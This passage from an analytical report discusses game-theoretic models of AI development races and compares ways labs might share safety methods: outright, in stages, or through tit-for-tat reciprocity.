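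Either the other developer or an outside institution punishes cheats. In one case, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher ends up faster. Developers that pledge, keep their word and punish cheats then become the most common type across much of the range where unsafe play would otherwise spread. If the punisher loses as much speed as the cheat, its speed falls to zero, and some developers start making false promises.

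Without pledges, punishment that hurts its target a lot and the punisher little also suppresses unsafe play when risk is low and developers as a group would earn more by being unsafe. Pledges avoid this because developers who honestly refuse to pledge go unpunished, so a regulator doesn't need to know the true level of risk in advance. This is attractive for minor products, but much less so when an honest refuser could cause a catastrophe for everyone.

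Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, suggest withholding knowledge as one way to punish developers that ignore safety, and sharing it as a reward for those that comply. The punishment works better with some kinds of knowledge than others. A developer slows down if it loses access to a rival's research on faster chips, but without the rival's safety tests it may go just as fast with a more dangerous system, which also harms the punisher. An agreement to exchange safety methods might therefore be easier to enforce if it also covered something else both sides wanted, such as computing power or commercial data.

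People seem to reciprocate in repeated races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that players tended to copy their opponent's last move, though its analysis doesn't prove that one player's move caused the next. The paper also presents a model in which players can be always safe, always unsafe, or can copy their opponent after starting either safe or unsafe. When the maximum risk is 90%, the only equilibrium is for everyone to start safe and then copy, yet real players often chose the unsafe option at that level. Reciprocity can sustain safe play in theory, but players who start unsafe may end up copying each other's unsafe choices.

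### Unconditional, staged and tit-for-tat sharing

A helper can share a method unconditionally, deliver it in stages as the recipient meets agreed conditions, or share only while the recipient shares in return. No published model found so far compares all three for safety methods, so the comparison here is inferred from the models above.

| Scheme | What the helper must observe | How long the relationship must last | Must the method come in parts? |
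|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Nothing | Any length | No |
| Staged | Whether the recipient met the last condition | Until the last part, with no fixed end that both can foresee | Yes |
| Tit-for-tat | Whether the recipient shared something useful | Long, with an uncertain end | Yes, or both sides need a supply of new methods |

Unconditional sharing makes sense when the helper's own protection is worth more than the lead it gives up. The American designs for permissive action links are a plausible example, since an accident with Soviet weapons could have harmed the United States. The helper doesn't need to see what the recipient does in return. But the helper can't be sure that total risk will fall, for the reasons given in earlier sections, and it has no way to respond if the recipient uses the help to speed up.

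Staged sharing limits that danger. Suppose sharing a complete method would shrink the helper's lead by 10 units, and the helper divides the method into ten equal parts. If the recipient breaks its promise after the first part, the helper has lost only 1 unit. The recipient could promise to let inspectors see test results or to delay a deployment. However, a fixed list of parts has the same weakness as the payments in Stafford and Trager's model. The recipient has no reason to keep its promise after the last part arrives, and both sides know this from the start. The helper can reduce the problem by continuing to improve the method, so it always has another update to withhold.

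Tit-for-tat requires the most from both labs because each must have methods that the other wants and be able to judge whether what it received is good. A lab can easily see that a file has arrived, but not that the sender kept a better version. In the repeated example, tit-for-tat needs the same weight of 1/3 as the grim trigger but recovers better from mistakes. If one lab accidentally fails to share, the grim trigger leaves both with 1 per round permanently. Under tit-for-tat, the labs take turns retaliating and get 4 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts propose studying apology and forgiveness as ways to stop such cycles. A lab that sometimes shared again after the other had withheld would restore full cooperation sooner, but it would also be easier to exploit.

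Some methods are easier to share in parts than others. A navy could share a library of known targeting faults in drone swarms one type of fault at a time. But it couldn't split up a single insight, such as the discovery that a certain radar reflection makes the drones fire on friendly ships, because one sentence would reveal all of it.

The helper could also keep the method and offer only its use. Stafford and Trager mention a similar option for technology in general, in which the laggard can use a system without learning how it works. A lab might use its own computers to run safety tests for its rival, and stop if the rival broke their agreement. The rival would keep the results of past tests but could not test its next system. This gives the helper a stronger threat than sharing the method itself, but the rival would have to let the helper examine its systems. Two companies might accept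 that if a trusted third party ran the tests, but two hostile militaries probably would not.
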